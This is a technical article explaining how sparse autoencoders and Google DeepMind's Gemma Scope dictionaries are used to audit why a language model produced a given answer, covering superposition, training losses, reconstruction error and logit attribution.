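# Using sparse autoencoder features to audit why a language model gave an answer

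## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it find inside a language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that a person can't understand by looking at them. The SAE rewrites each list as a short sum of entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. The method became popular in 2023, and Google DeepMind has since published ready-made dictionaries, called Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma models.

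An auditor can use such a dictionary to investigate why a model gave a particular answer. The auditor could instead read the model's written reasoning, but that may be incomplete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### From text to a next-token probability

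A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which starts as a fixed entry for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all parts of the model share. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

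Since the layers only ever add, the final vector is a plain sum of the starting entry and everything the layers wrote. To predict the next token, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out, the model multiplies this final vector by a separate output vector for each token $w$ in its vocabulary. The result is that token's raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

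$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_w}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v}}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here. If the correct answer leads the strongest wrong answer by 2, it is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, which means 88% against 12% when no other token has a real chance. This lead is the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one. And because the final vector is a sum, an auditor can estimate how much any one piece of the sum added to the margin (real models rescale the vector just before the last step, so the estimate is approximate).

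### Why not read the neurons?

Neurons, the single units inside a layer's MLP, are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image model has a neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an auditor learns very little from seeing one fire.

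The residual stream is even harder to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that nothing in the architecture makes its individual entries special. If one applied an invertible transformation to the vectors and undid it in the weights that read them, the model would behave the same with completely different entries in its residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues also gave the first full statement of what became the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents properties of the text as directions in activation space, and represents more properties than the space has dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so the space can hold many more properties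 if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one property makes several others look faintly present. The interference stays low if the properties are sparse, meaning that any given token involves only a few of them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" showed this in very small networks that had to compress five made-up properties of differing importance into two numbers. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

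*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, where the gain is easy to check by hand. Suppose two properties, each present with probability $p$, are stored in a single number. The first property adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A rule that interprets positive values as the first property and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. With $p = 0.01$, that happens once in 10,000 cases. Using the number for one property alone would mean missing the other once in 100. The rule has to be nonlinear, because the best linear rule recovers only half the variance of each property, however rare the properties are.

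None of this shows that large language models work the same way, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Shi and colleagues list rival explanations of polysemantic neurons. Feature directions at right angles to each other also produce them if the directions don't line up with the neurons, and polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known image model. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable properties have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

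An SAE only needs activations to be well approximated by sums of a few directions out of many, which is a weaker assumption than the full hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether the model really works this way or whether such sums are only a convenient description after the fact. Training an SAE produces a dictionary in either case, so getting one doesn't settle the question.

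### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation with $D$ entries, and let the dictionary have $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. The version below follows Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with lighter notation. The encoder computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a vector of $D$ encoder weights, the dot is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and $b_i$ is a single number called the offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A negative offset therefore sets a threshold, and a feature whose dot product is below that threshold gets strength zero.

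The decoder rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c$ is a constant vector and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. What the dictionary fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts $w_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to lower the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

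$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths, each weighted by the length of its direction $\lVert d_i \rVert$, and multiplies the sum by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the SAE could reduce the penalty almost to zero by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

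This loss includes neither feature labels nor the language model's output. A person or another model has to label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Because training never involves a feature's effect on later computation, Bricken and colleagues treat a sensible effect as independent evidence that the feature is more than a pattern in the data.

The literature uses the word "feature" in two senses. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses it for a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes. In SAE work it usually means a dictionary entry, which is at best an estimate of such a property.

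### A dictionary with three entries

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, each of length 1: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. For now, the encoder weights equal the directions, so each strength is the dot product of the activation and a direction, and we drop any strength below 4.5.

The activation $(3, 4)$ gives strengths of 3, 4 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. Only the third passes, and $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, so one feature reconstructs the activation exactly. Features 1 and 2 could also have reconstructed it exactly, with strengths 3 and 4, but their total strength would have been 7 instead of 5, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the single feature.

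Now take $(5, 5)$. The strengths are 5, 5 and 7, and all three pass. The decoder adds them up:

$$5\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0, 1) + 7\,(0.6, 0.8) = (9.2,\ 10.6)$$

That is about twice the right answer. Features 1 and 2 already account for the whole activation, but feature 3 also fires because its direction overlaps with both of theirs, so the decoder adds nearly the same vector a second time. This is an example of interference. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. At a threshold of 6, only feature 3 fires for $(5, 5)$, giving a tolerable $(4.2, 5.6)$, but no feature fires for $(3, 4)$.

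What does help is to let the encoder weights differ from the directions. Keep the three directions, drop the threshold, and give feature 1 the weights $(1, -0.75)$, feature 2 the weights $(-4/3, 1)$ and feature 3 the weights $(0, 1.25)$. The activation $(3, 4)$ again activates feature 3 alone, with strength 5. The activation $(5, 5)$ now gives strengths of 1.25, 0 and 6.25, and

$$1.25\,(1, 0) + 6.25\,(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)$$

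The $-0.75$ subtracts from feature 1 whatever feature 3 already covers. But these weights don't work for every input, since they turn $(0, 4)$ into $(3, 8)$. Good encoder weights depend on which activations occur, so the autoencoder has to learn them from data.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Shi and colleagues show that when the directions are evenly spread and the reading is purely linear, using the directions as weights multiplies the error by the ratio of directions to dimensions, compared with the best weights. But Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced the weights to equal the directions and saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, though they saw some on MLP activations. Presumably the overlaps between directions in a space of 512 or 1,024 dimensions are mostly far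 smaller than the 0.6 and 0.8 of the toy case, and the learned offsets compensate for much of the remaining overlap.

Unlike the equations above, the toy case leaves any strength above the threshold unchanged, as the JumpReLU function in Gemma Scope does. A plain ReLU with an offset of $-4.5$ would have reduced the 5 to 0.5.

### What the first dictionaries contained

Sparse autoencoders are older than today's language models. According to *Position* (2025), an essay on using SAEs to discover unknowns, Coates and Ng in 2011 and Makhzani and Frey in 2014 trained them directly on images and got features such as edges. In the autumn of 2023 two groups published results on language models. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, while Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into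 4,096 features. Whether the method would work on a model that people actually used remained an open question until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized product. Interest has since spread to other tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of feature strengths with a passage of English. By December 2026 Lindsey had reported that Anthropic's team had shifted its priorities from decomposing whole models towards work that helps safety within about 18 months.

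The Arabic-script feature found by Bricken and colleagues is an example of a good feature. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The share drops to 25% when the feature is barely active, so weak activity is much weaker evidence of Arabic script. Setting the feature's strength to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely fires on a mixture of non-English languages, so no neuron does the same job.

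The researchers who found that feature say they picked it by hand. To judge typical ones, one of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The scale was subjective and the scorer was an author of the paper, but features also came out as more interpretable than neurons in two automated tests.

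Cunningham and colleagues report more mixed results. They had GPT-4 write a label for each feature, then scored how well a model could predict the feature's strength on new text from the label alone. On average, their features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. But the first five features in one dictionary scored between $-0.11$ and 0.57, so some labels had no predictive value, and the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer. A feature that responded to one specific thing could also have a narrow effect on the model's output. Removing one that fires on apostrophes mainly lowered the logit of the letter "s", which usually follows an apostrophe in English.

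The features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were more abstract. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on both descriptions and pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other features fire on sarcasm, security holes in code, flattery and deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the deception features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. An auditor may find a deception feature active because the model is summarising a spy novel.

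These dictionaries also failed to capture part of the activations. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstructed ones, the model kept 79% of the MLP's benefit to prediction. If the cause of an answer is in the part that the features don't capture, a list of features won't include it.

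### What an auditor may want to know

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question and an SAE lists the active features. People ask at least three different questions about such a list, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

Auditors usually want to know which internal quantities caused an answer, and a feature's activity alone can't establish that. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that an activation contains some information about a property. The next three are that the information can be read out accurately, that the method has found the right direction, and that the rebuilt activation can stand in for the original. At the fifth level, someone intervenes on the feature and sees behaviour change through the expected route. At the sixth, the account also predicts cases it was not fitted to. A causal explanation of an answer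 belongs on the top two levels, because information can be readable in a network that doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues, whom Shi and colleagues cite, showed that a reader can extract, for every pair of inputs, whether both are present from suitable networks with random weights, even though nothing in those networks has learned to use that information.

The auditor also checks robustness, meaning whether the same features would have the same effect after changes that should not matter. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) included such changes in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, their study of two Gemma 3 models on eight question sets. They wrote each question in three formats, with different option labels ("A.", "(A)" or "A:") and different cues for the answer, and they put the options in four different orders. Suppose a feature raises the margin when the correct answer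 is option A but lowers it when the same answer moves to option C. The feature may well have influenced the original answer, but an explanation based on the question's subject matter would be wrong because the feature tracks the answer's position.

A model's confidence may be the probability it assigns to its answer or a figure it writes in its output. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is measured over many answers, so a calibrated model can still be confident in individual answers for poor reasons. An auditor would like confidence to fall when the features that represent the relevant facts weaken, and to stay the same when only the formatting changes.

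A feature can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that a feature may be more active on wrong answers because it tracks uncertainty, topic or answer format, without making the model more likely to choose the wrong option. Such a feature would still be useful for detecting wrong answers. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a random positive case, such as a wrong answer, a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

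## What is in Gemma Scope, and how much of the model does it capture?

Training dictionaries for a modern model takes more computing power than most auditors have, so they usually use published ones. Google DeepMind has released two large collections, for the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families of open models. Both leave part of the activations unexplained, and an auditor needs to know how large that part is before relying on a list of features.

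### The 2024 release

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) is a collection of more than 400 SAEs trained on Gemma 2, with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, named after their approximate number of parameters in billions. The collection covers three places in every layer of the two smaller models: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP has added its output.

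| Model | Places covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all three places in all 26 layers | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| Gemma 2 9B | all three places in all 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 27B | residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16,384 and 131,072 |

A few layers of the 2B and 9B models also have residual-stream dictionaries in other sizes, up to about a million features. Each dictionary comes in several versions that differ in how many features are active at once, which brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

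Each SAE was trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens of mostly English text, similar to the first Gemma models' training data. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The project used about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, according to the same announcement.

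### JumpReLU, and why it counts features

The ReLU autoencoders described earlier pay a penalty on the size of each strength, and this distorts the strengths. Take one feature whose direction has length 1, and suppose the activation really contains an amount $s$ of that direction. If the SAE gives the feature strength $f$, the squared error along this direction is $(s - f)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda f$. Their sum is lowest at

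$$f = s - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

so training pulls the strength below its true value even when the feature clearly belongs in the reconstruction. This is called shrinkage.

If the penalty is instead a flat $\lambda$ for any active feature, however strong, the best choice is $f = s$ when $s^2 > \lambda$ and $f = 0$ otherwise. With $\lambda = 4$, a true strength of 5 becomes 3 under the old penalty and stays at 5 under the new one. A true strength of 1.5 becomes zero under both.

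Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built an SAE that works this way. The encoder first computes $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for each feature, as before. It then compares $z_i$ with a threshold $\theta_i$ that belongs to that feature alone:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This function is called JumpReLU because the strength jumps from zero straight to $\theta_i$. The separate threshold keeps out false alarms without lowering the strengths that pass, as the offset of a plain ReLU would. The loss is

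$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. This number doesn't depend on how long the directions are, so the penalty no longer needs the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$.

The threshold is hard to train because training relies on small changes in the loss, and moving the threshold slightly usually doesn't change the loss for any single activation. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, because a few have a $z_i$ very close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the activations whose $z_i$ falls in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. If switching the feature on for these activations reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$ on average, training lowers the threshold. Otherwise, it raises the threshold.

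On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as two rival designs with the same number of active features, and five human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. However, a small group of JumpReLU features were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,072 features, or fewer than 80, but an auditor will often see them in the lists for unrelated answers because they are active so frequently.

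### Three measures of quality

The first measure, L0, is the average number of active features per token. When L0 is low, an auditor has few features to read for each token.

The second is the fraction of variance unexplained. It is the average squared length of the reconstruction error, divided by what that average would be if the SAE always returned the mean activation. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean.

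The third measure is how much the model's loss rises when researchers replace the activation at some layer with its reconstruction and let the remaining layers run. The loss is the average of $-\log_2 P(w)$ over all tokens, where $P(w)$ is the probability the model gave to the token $w$ that came next. Unlike the second measure, this one depends on how much the errors affect later layers.

Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, about halfway through the model, is a typical place to look. For one of that layer's residual-stream dictionaries, which has 16,384 features, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports an L0 of 41, so about one feature in 400 is active on a given token. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, which allows a rough estimate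 of how much they miss. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, as is roughly expected when rescaling can't improve the fit, it has $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the activation's squared length and is about 44% as long as the activation.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) reports the loss for a similar case, layer 12 of the first-generation Gemma-2B with an older ReLU dictionary of the same size. Keeping only the 64 strongest features on each token raised the loss from 5.94 to 6.41 bits. After a rise of 0.47 bits, the model typically gives the right token $2^{-0.47} \approx 72\%$ of the probability it gave before. Gemma Scope probably does better because its newer design reconstructs more accurately, but these figures don't show by how much.

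Lieberum and colleagues found that the loss rises more for residual-stream dictionaries than for those trained on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance is similar. They think this is because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass on. The output of a single MLP is only a small part of that stream, so even a large error in it does little damage. In tests of Gemma Scope with *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, larger dictionaries consistently preserved more of the model's predictions.

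### Why a small average can hide a large error

A small average rise in loss can hide large errors on a few tokens. Suppose the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged on 990 of 1,000 tokens and raises it by 5 bits on each of the other ten. The average rise is only 0.05 bits, but on those ten tokens the probability of the right answer falls to 1/32 of its former value. Most tokens in ordinary text don't matter to an auditor, who may care only about the one where the model commits to option B.

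The average rise in loss also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues found the smallest rise on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and the largest on Europarl, a collection of multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. When they inserted base-model reconstructions into the instruction-tuned model while it was reading users' prompts, the loss sometimes fell. They attribute this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to write replies rather than predict what users will type. The loss can therefore improve even though the reconstruction has changed what the model computes.

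Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal show that a reconstruction can work well on one prompt and badly on a similar one. They had Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, complete two simple deductions. In the first, every violinist is a musician, no musician is completely silent on stage, and Mira is a violinist, so Mira is not completely "silent". Replacing the activation at layer 24 with its reconstruction barely changed the model's prediction. The second prompt has a similar logical structure but is about enzymes in a tray, and should end in "insoluble". The original model began the right word, but with the reconstruction it predicted "a". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal, was 0.01 for the first prompt and 1.47 for the second. The researchers kept 64 active features in a dictionary designed for 192, which made the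 reconstruction worse than it had to be. But this was true for both prompts, and only testing each one could have revealed the difference between them.

### A certificate for the average

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's main aim was a mathematical guarantee. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's average loss, over all text from the same source as the test data, and it has to pass through the reconstruction:

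$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta \hat{\eta} + \text{sampling allowance}$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's true average loss. $\hat{R}(h)$ is the measured loss of the model with the reconstruction inserted, using only features that appeared in an earlier calibration text. $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the absolute difference between the original and reconstructed models' losses on each sequence, averaged over sequences. $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of test cases that need a feature that did not appear in the calibration text, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The last term accounts for the chance that the test sample was unrepresentative, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The limit holds with 95% confidence.

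For the older Gemma-2B dictionary, 3,008 test sequences gave an upper limit of 8.34 bits on the loss. Of this, 6.41 bits are the measured loss, about 1.44 are the sampling allowance, and nearly all the rest is the reconstruction gap. The researchers count a limit as informative if it is below 17.97 bits, the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A stricter version of the limit, whose allowance covers every possible set of features of the same size, was 16.91 bits, only slightly below that threshold.

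Testing the original model directly gives a tighter upper limit on its loss, 6.34 bits, without an SAE. The certificate is useful because it fails when the SAE's reconstruction is bad enough. At layers 4 to 16 of Llama-3-8B it would fail even with unlimited test data, while at layer 30 it passed easily. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers, so later layers aren't always safer.

However, passing doesn't require much. The Gemma reconstruction that passed also lowered the model's accuracy on two tests of common sense, from 77.6% to 71.0% on PIQA and from 54.7% to 45.5% on HellaSwag. At least 9% of the HellaSwag answers therefore went from right to wrong. An auditor who picked one of those questions would be explaining an answer that the features alone do not produce.

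The limit also applies only to the average, so it can hold even if the reconstruction fails completely on the prompt under investigation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it does not cover the meaning of individual features or their causal role. They also tested whether the learned features mattered by giving each feature's strength to a different, randomly chosen feature, which made the loss gap much larger. They point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might react the same way.

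### What is in the reconstruction error?

For every token, an auditor can compute the exact error, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary missed. The model uses this part too, but nothing in it has a label.

Suppose that at the final layer the correct answer leads by a margin of 2, with the features contributing 0.5 and the error contributing 1.5. A list of features would then account for only a quarter of the lead, even if every label were accurate. This sum isn't available at earlier layers, because later layers transform the error before it reaches the answer. But the auditor can insert the reconstruction on that prompt and check whether the answer or its margin changes. If the answer changes, the listed features are not enough to explain it. If the answer stays the same, they are enough to produce it from that layer on, though the error may still have contributed to the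 original answer.

The error has a lot of structure, which matters for an audit because random noise would be unlikely to contain a reason for the model's answer. Engels and colleagues tested for structure in the error on Gemma Scope and on a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a fixed matrix that predicts the error when multiplied by the activation. Depending on the dictionary, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. The size of the error was even easier to predict. Across most dictionaries, a weighted sum of the activation's entries accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger dictionaries also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so some kinds of text are consistently hard to reconstruct.

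They then split the error into the part that the matrix predicts, called linear error, and the rest, called nonlinear error. Linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, which fits the idea that it contains directions the smaller dictionaries had no room for. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. It fell somewhat in the other layers they examined. Searching harder for the best combination of existing features reduced the total error by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

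Engels and colleagues suspect that nonlinear error differs in kind from linear error, and that SAEs may never learn it. Part of their evidence is fairly weak. When they trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. The fact that nonlinear error doesn't shrink is stronger evidence, although it comes from a limited number of published SAEs.

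More important for an auditor, both kinds of error affected the model's predictions. When the researchers added either one back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. The reason for an answer could therefore lie in either kind of error, and a larger dictionary would probably recover only some of what is missing.

### Gemma Scope 2

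In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second collection, for Gemma 3, covering every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept JumpReLU but changed the penalty, which is now based on the squared difference between the number of active features and a chosen target. A second penalty applies to features that are active too often, and its aggressive form removed every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

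Another change deals with feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for fruit and another for apples. Both should be active on the word "apple", but the sparsity penalty favours using one. The SAE can do this by building the general direction for fruit into the apple feature and leaving the fruit feature inactive. An auditor who checks whether the fruit feature is active would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented fruit.

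Matryoshka training works against absorption. It orders the features and requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. If the fruit feature is in the first part and the apple feature isn't, the fruit feature has to be active on apples. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the method reduces absorption, a more modest claim than the official post's, which is that it "resolves certain flaws". McDougall and colleagues leave open whether it also helps with feature splitting, where a broad feature breaks into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows.

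The second collection also has transcoders for every layer, which predict an MLP's output from its input and which auditors use to trace computation. It includes crosscoders that describe four layers with one shared set of features, because a property spread over several layers can look incomplete in each of them. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of all the MLPs together. The team trained a few of the SAEs further so that the reconstruction stays close to the original activation and the model's output stays close to the original when the reconstruction is inserted.

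The largest practical gain may be for chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions. Nearly all of the 2024 dictionaries were for base models. To test whether these also work on a chat model, Lieberum and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then reconstructed its activations with dictionaries made for the base model and for the chat model. The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the chat dictionaries, but left more of the variance unexplained. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. But those new features could be the important ones when an auditor is asking about a refusal or a flattering reply.

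Even the 2024 chat dictionaries were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. In Gemma Scope 2, every base dictionary has a chat counterpart, which starts from the base version and is then trained on replies the chat model generated. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card recommends the residual-stream dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 features for most purposes other than tracing whole computations. In these dictionaries, 30 to 60 features are active on a token.

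None of these changes removes the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues still list as open problems how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team may not be the one to solve them, since it had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority by the time it released the collection.

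## How are active features turned into an explanation of one answer?

Suppose an auditor gives Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model continues with "Austin". To find out why, the auditor runs the model once and records its activations. The encoder of a Gemma Scope dictionary turns each activation into feature strengths, and the auditor lists every feature with a strength above zero. About 40 features are active per token in each layer, so the list has around 10,000 entries for ten tokens and 26 layers.

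The labels help the auditor sort this list. "Texas" and "capital cities" look relevant, while "text after a colon" doesn't. But a label can be wrong, and a feature may have a large effect on the answer or none, however relevant its label looks. The auditor therefore estimates how much each feature contributed to the margin and shortlists the largest contributors. The auditor then changes those features inside the model and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

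### Direct logit attribution

The simplest estimate relies on the final vector being a sum. If feature $i$ is active on the last token, the dictionary attributes the piece $f_i d_i$ of the activation to it, where $f_i$ is its strength and $d_i$ its direction. Let $u_{\text{Austin}}$ and $u_{\text{Houston}}$ be the output vectors of the correct answer and of the strongest wrong one. The feature's contribution to the margin is

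$$C_i = f_i \; d_i \cdot (u_{\text{Austin}} - u_{\text{Houston}})$$

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. A feature with strength 8 and a dot product of 0.15 adds $8 \times 0.15 = 1.2$ logits, which multiplies the odds of "Austin" over "Houston" by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$. If two other features contribute $+0.9$ and $-0.6$, the three together account for 1.5 logits. If the margin is 2.0, the unexplained 0.5 comes from features the auditor left off the shortlist, the decoder's constant vector and the reconstruction error. If the dictionary is for an earlier layer than the final one, the unexplained part also includes the later layers' contributions.

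A small total can result from large contributions that cancel. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt ends "The appropriate next action is to" and the final layer added only 0.7 logits to the margin in total. Splitting that total with a dictionary of output vectors showed that features for verifying and checking added 3.5 logits, while features for "assume" and similar verbs, together with some others, cancelled most of that.

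The final normalisation makes all these numbers approximate. Just before the last step, Gemma divides the final vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. The usual solution is to record this divisor on the original run and divide every piece by it, so the contributions can still be added up. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead normalises each feature's piece separately, which is a rougher approximation. For example, the pieces $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ add up to $(3, 4)$, which has a root mean square of about 3.5. Dividing both pieces by that gives $(0.85, 0)$ and $(0, 1.13)$, but normalising them separately gives $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, which makes them look equally strong.

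Even with a shared divisor, a feature's contribution doesn't exactly predict the effect of removing the feature, because removal also changes the divisor. Without $(0, 4)$, the model would rescale the remaining $(3, 0)$ to $(1.41, 0)$, so it would count for more than before. Gemma 2 also compresses its final logits to keep them within a fixed limit. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore treats a feature's direct contributions as contributions to the logits before this compression, and doesn't compare their sizes between model families.

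A more serious problem is that direct logit attribution misses any effect a feature has through later layers. An early Texas feature may have a dot product near zero with the output vector for "Austin" and still activate a later feature that promotes "Austin". Features on the word "Dallas" make no direct contribution to the prediction after "is", because information moves between tokens only through attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues apply the formula to features in the text of a question, using the highest strength each one reaches there, but only as a heuristic for choosing which features to test.

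### Following effects through later layers

A gradient takes the later layers into account. It measures how much the margin $m$ would change per unit of a very small change in a feature's strength, through every route in the model at once. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the features in a layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the resulting estimate for larger changes:

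$$\Delta m \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\, \Delta f_j$$

To estimate the effect of switching off feature $j$, the auditor sets $\Delta f_j = -f_j$. The book recommends using large scores to choose which features to test by experiment, because the formula is accurate only if the model's response to a large change is proportional to its response to a tiny one.

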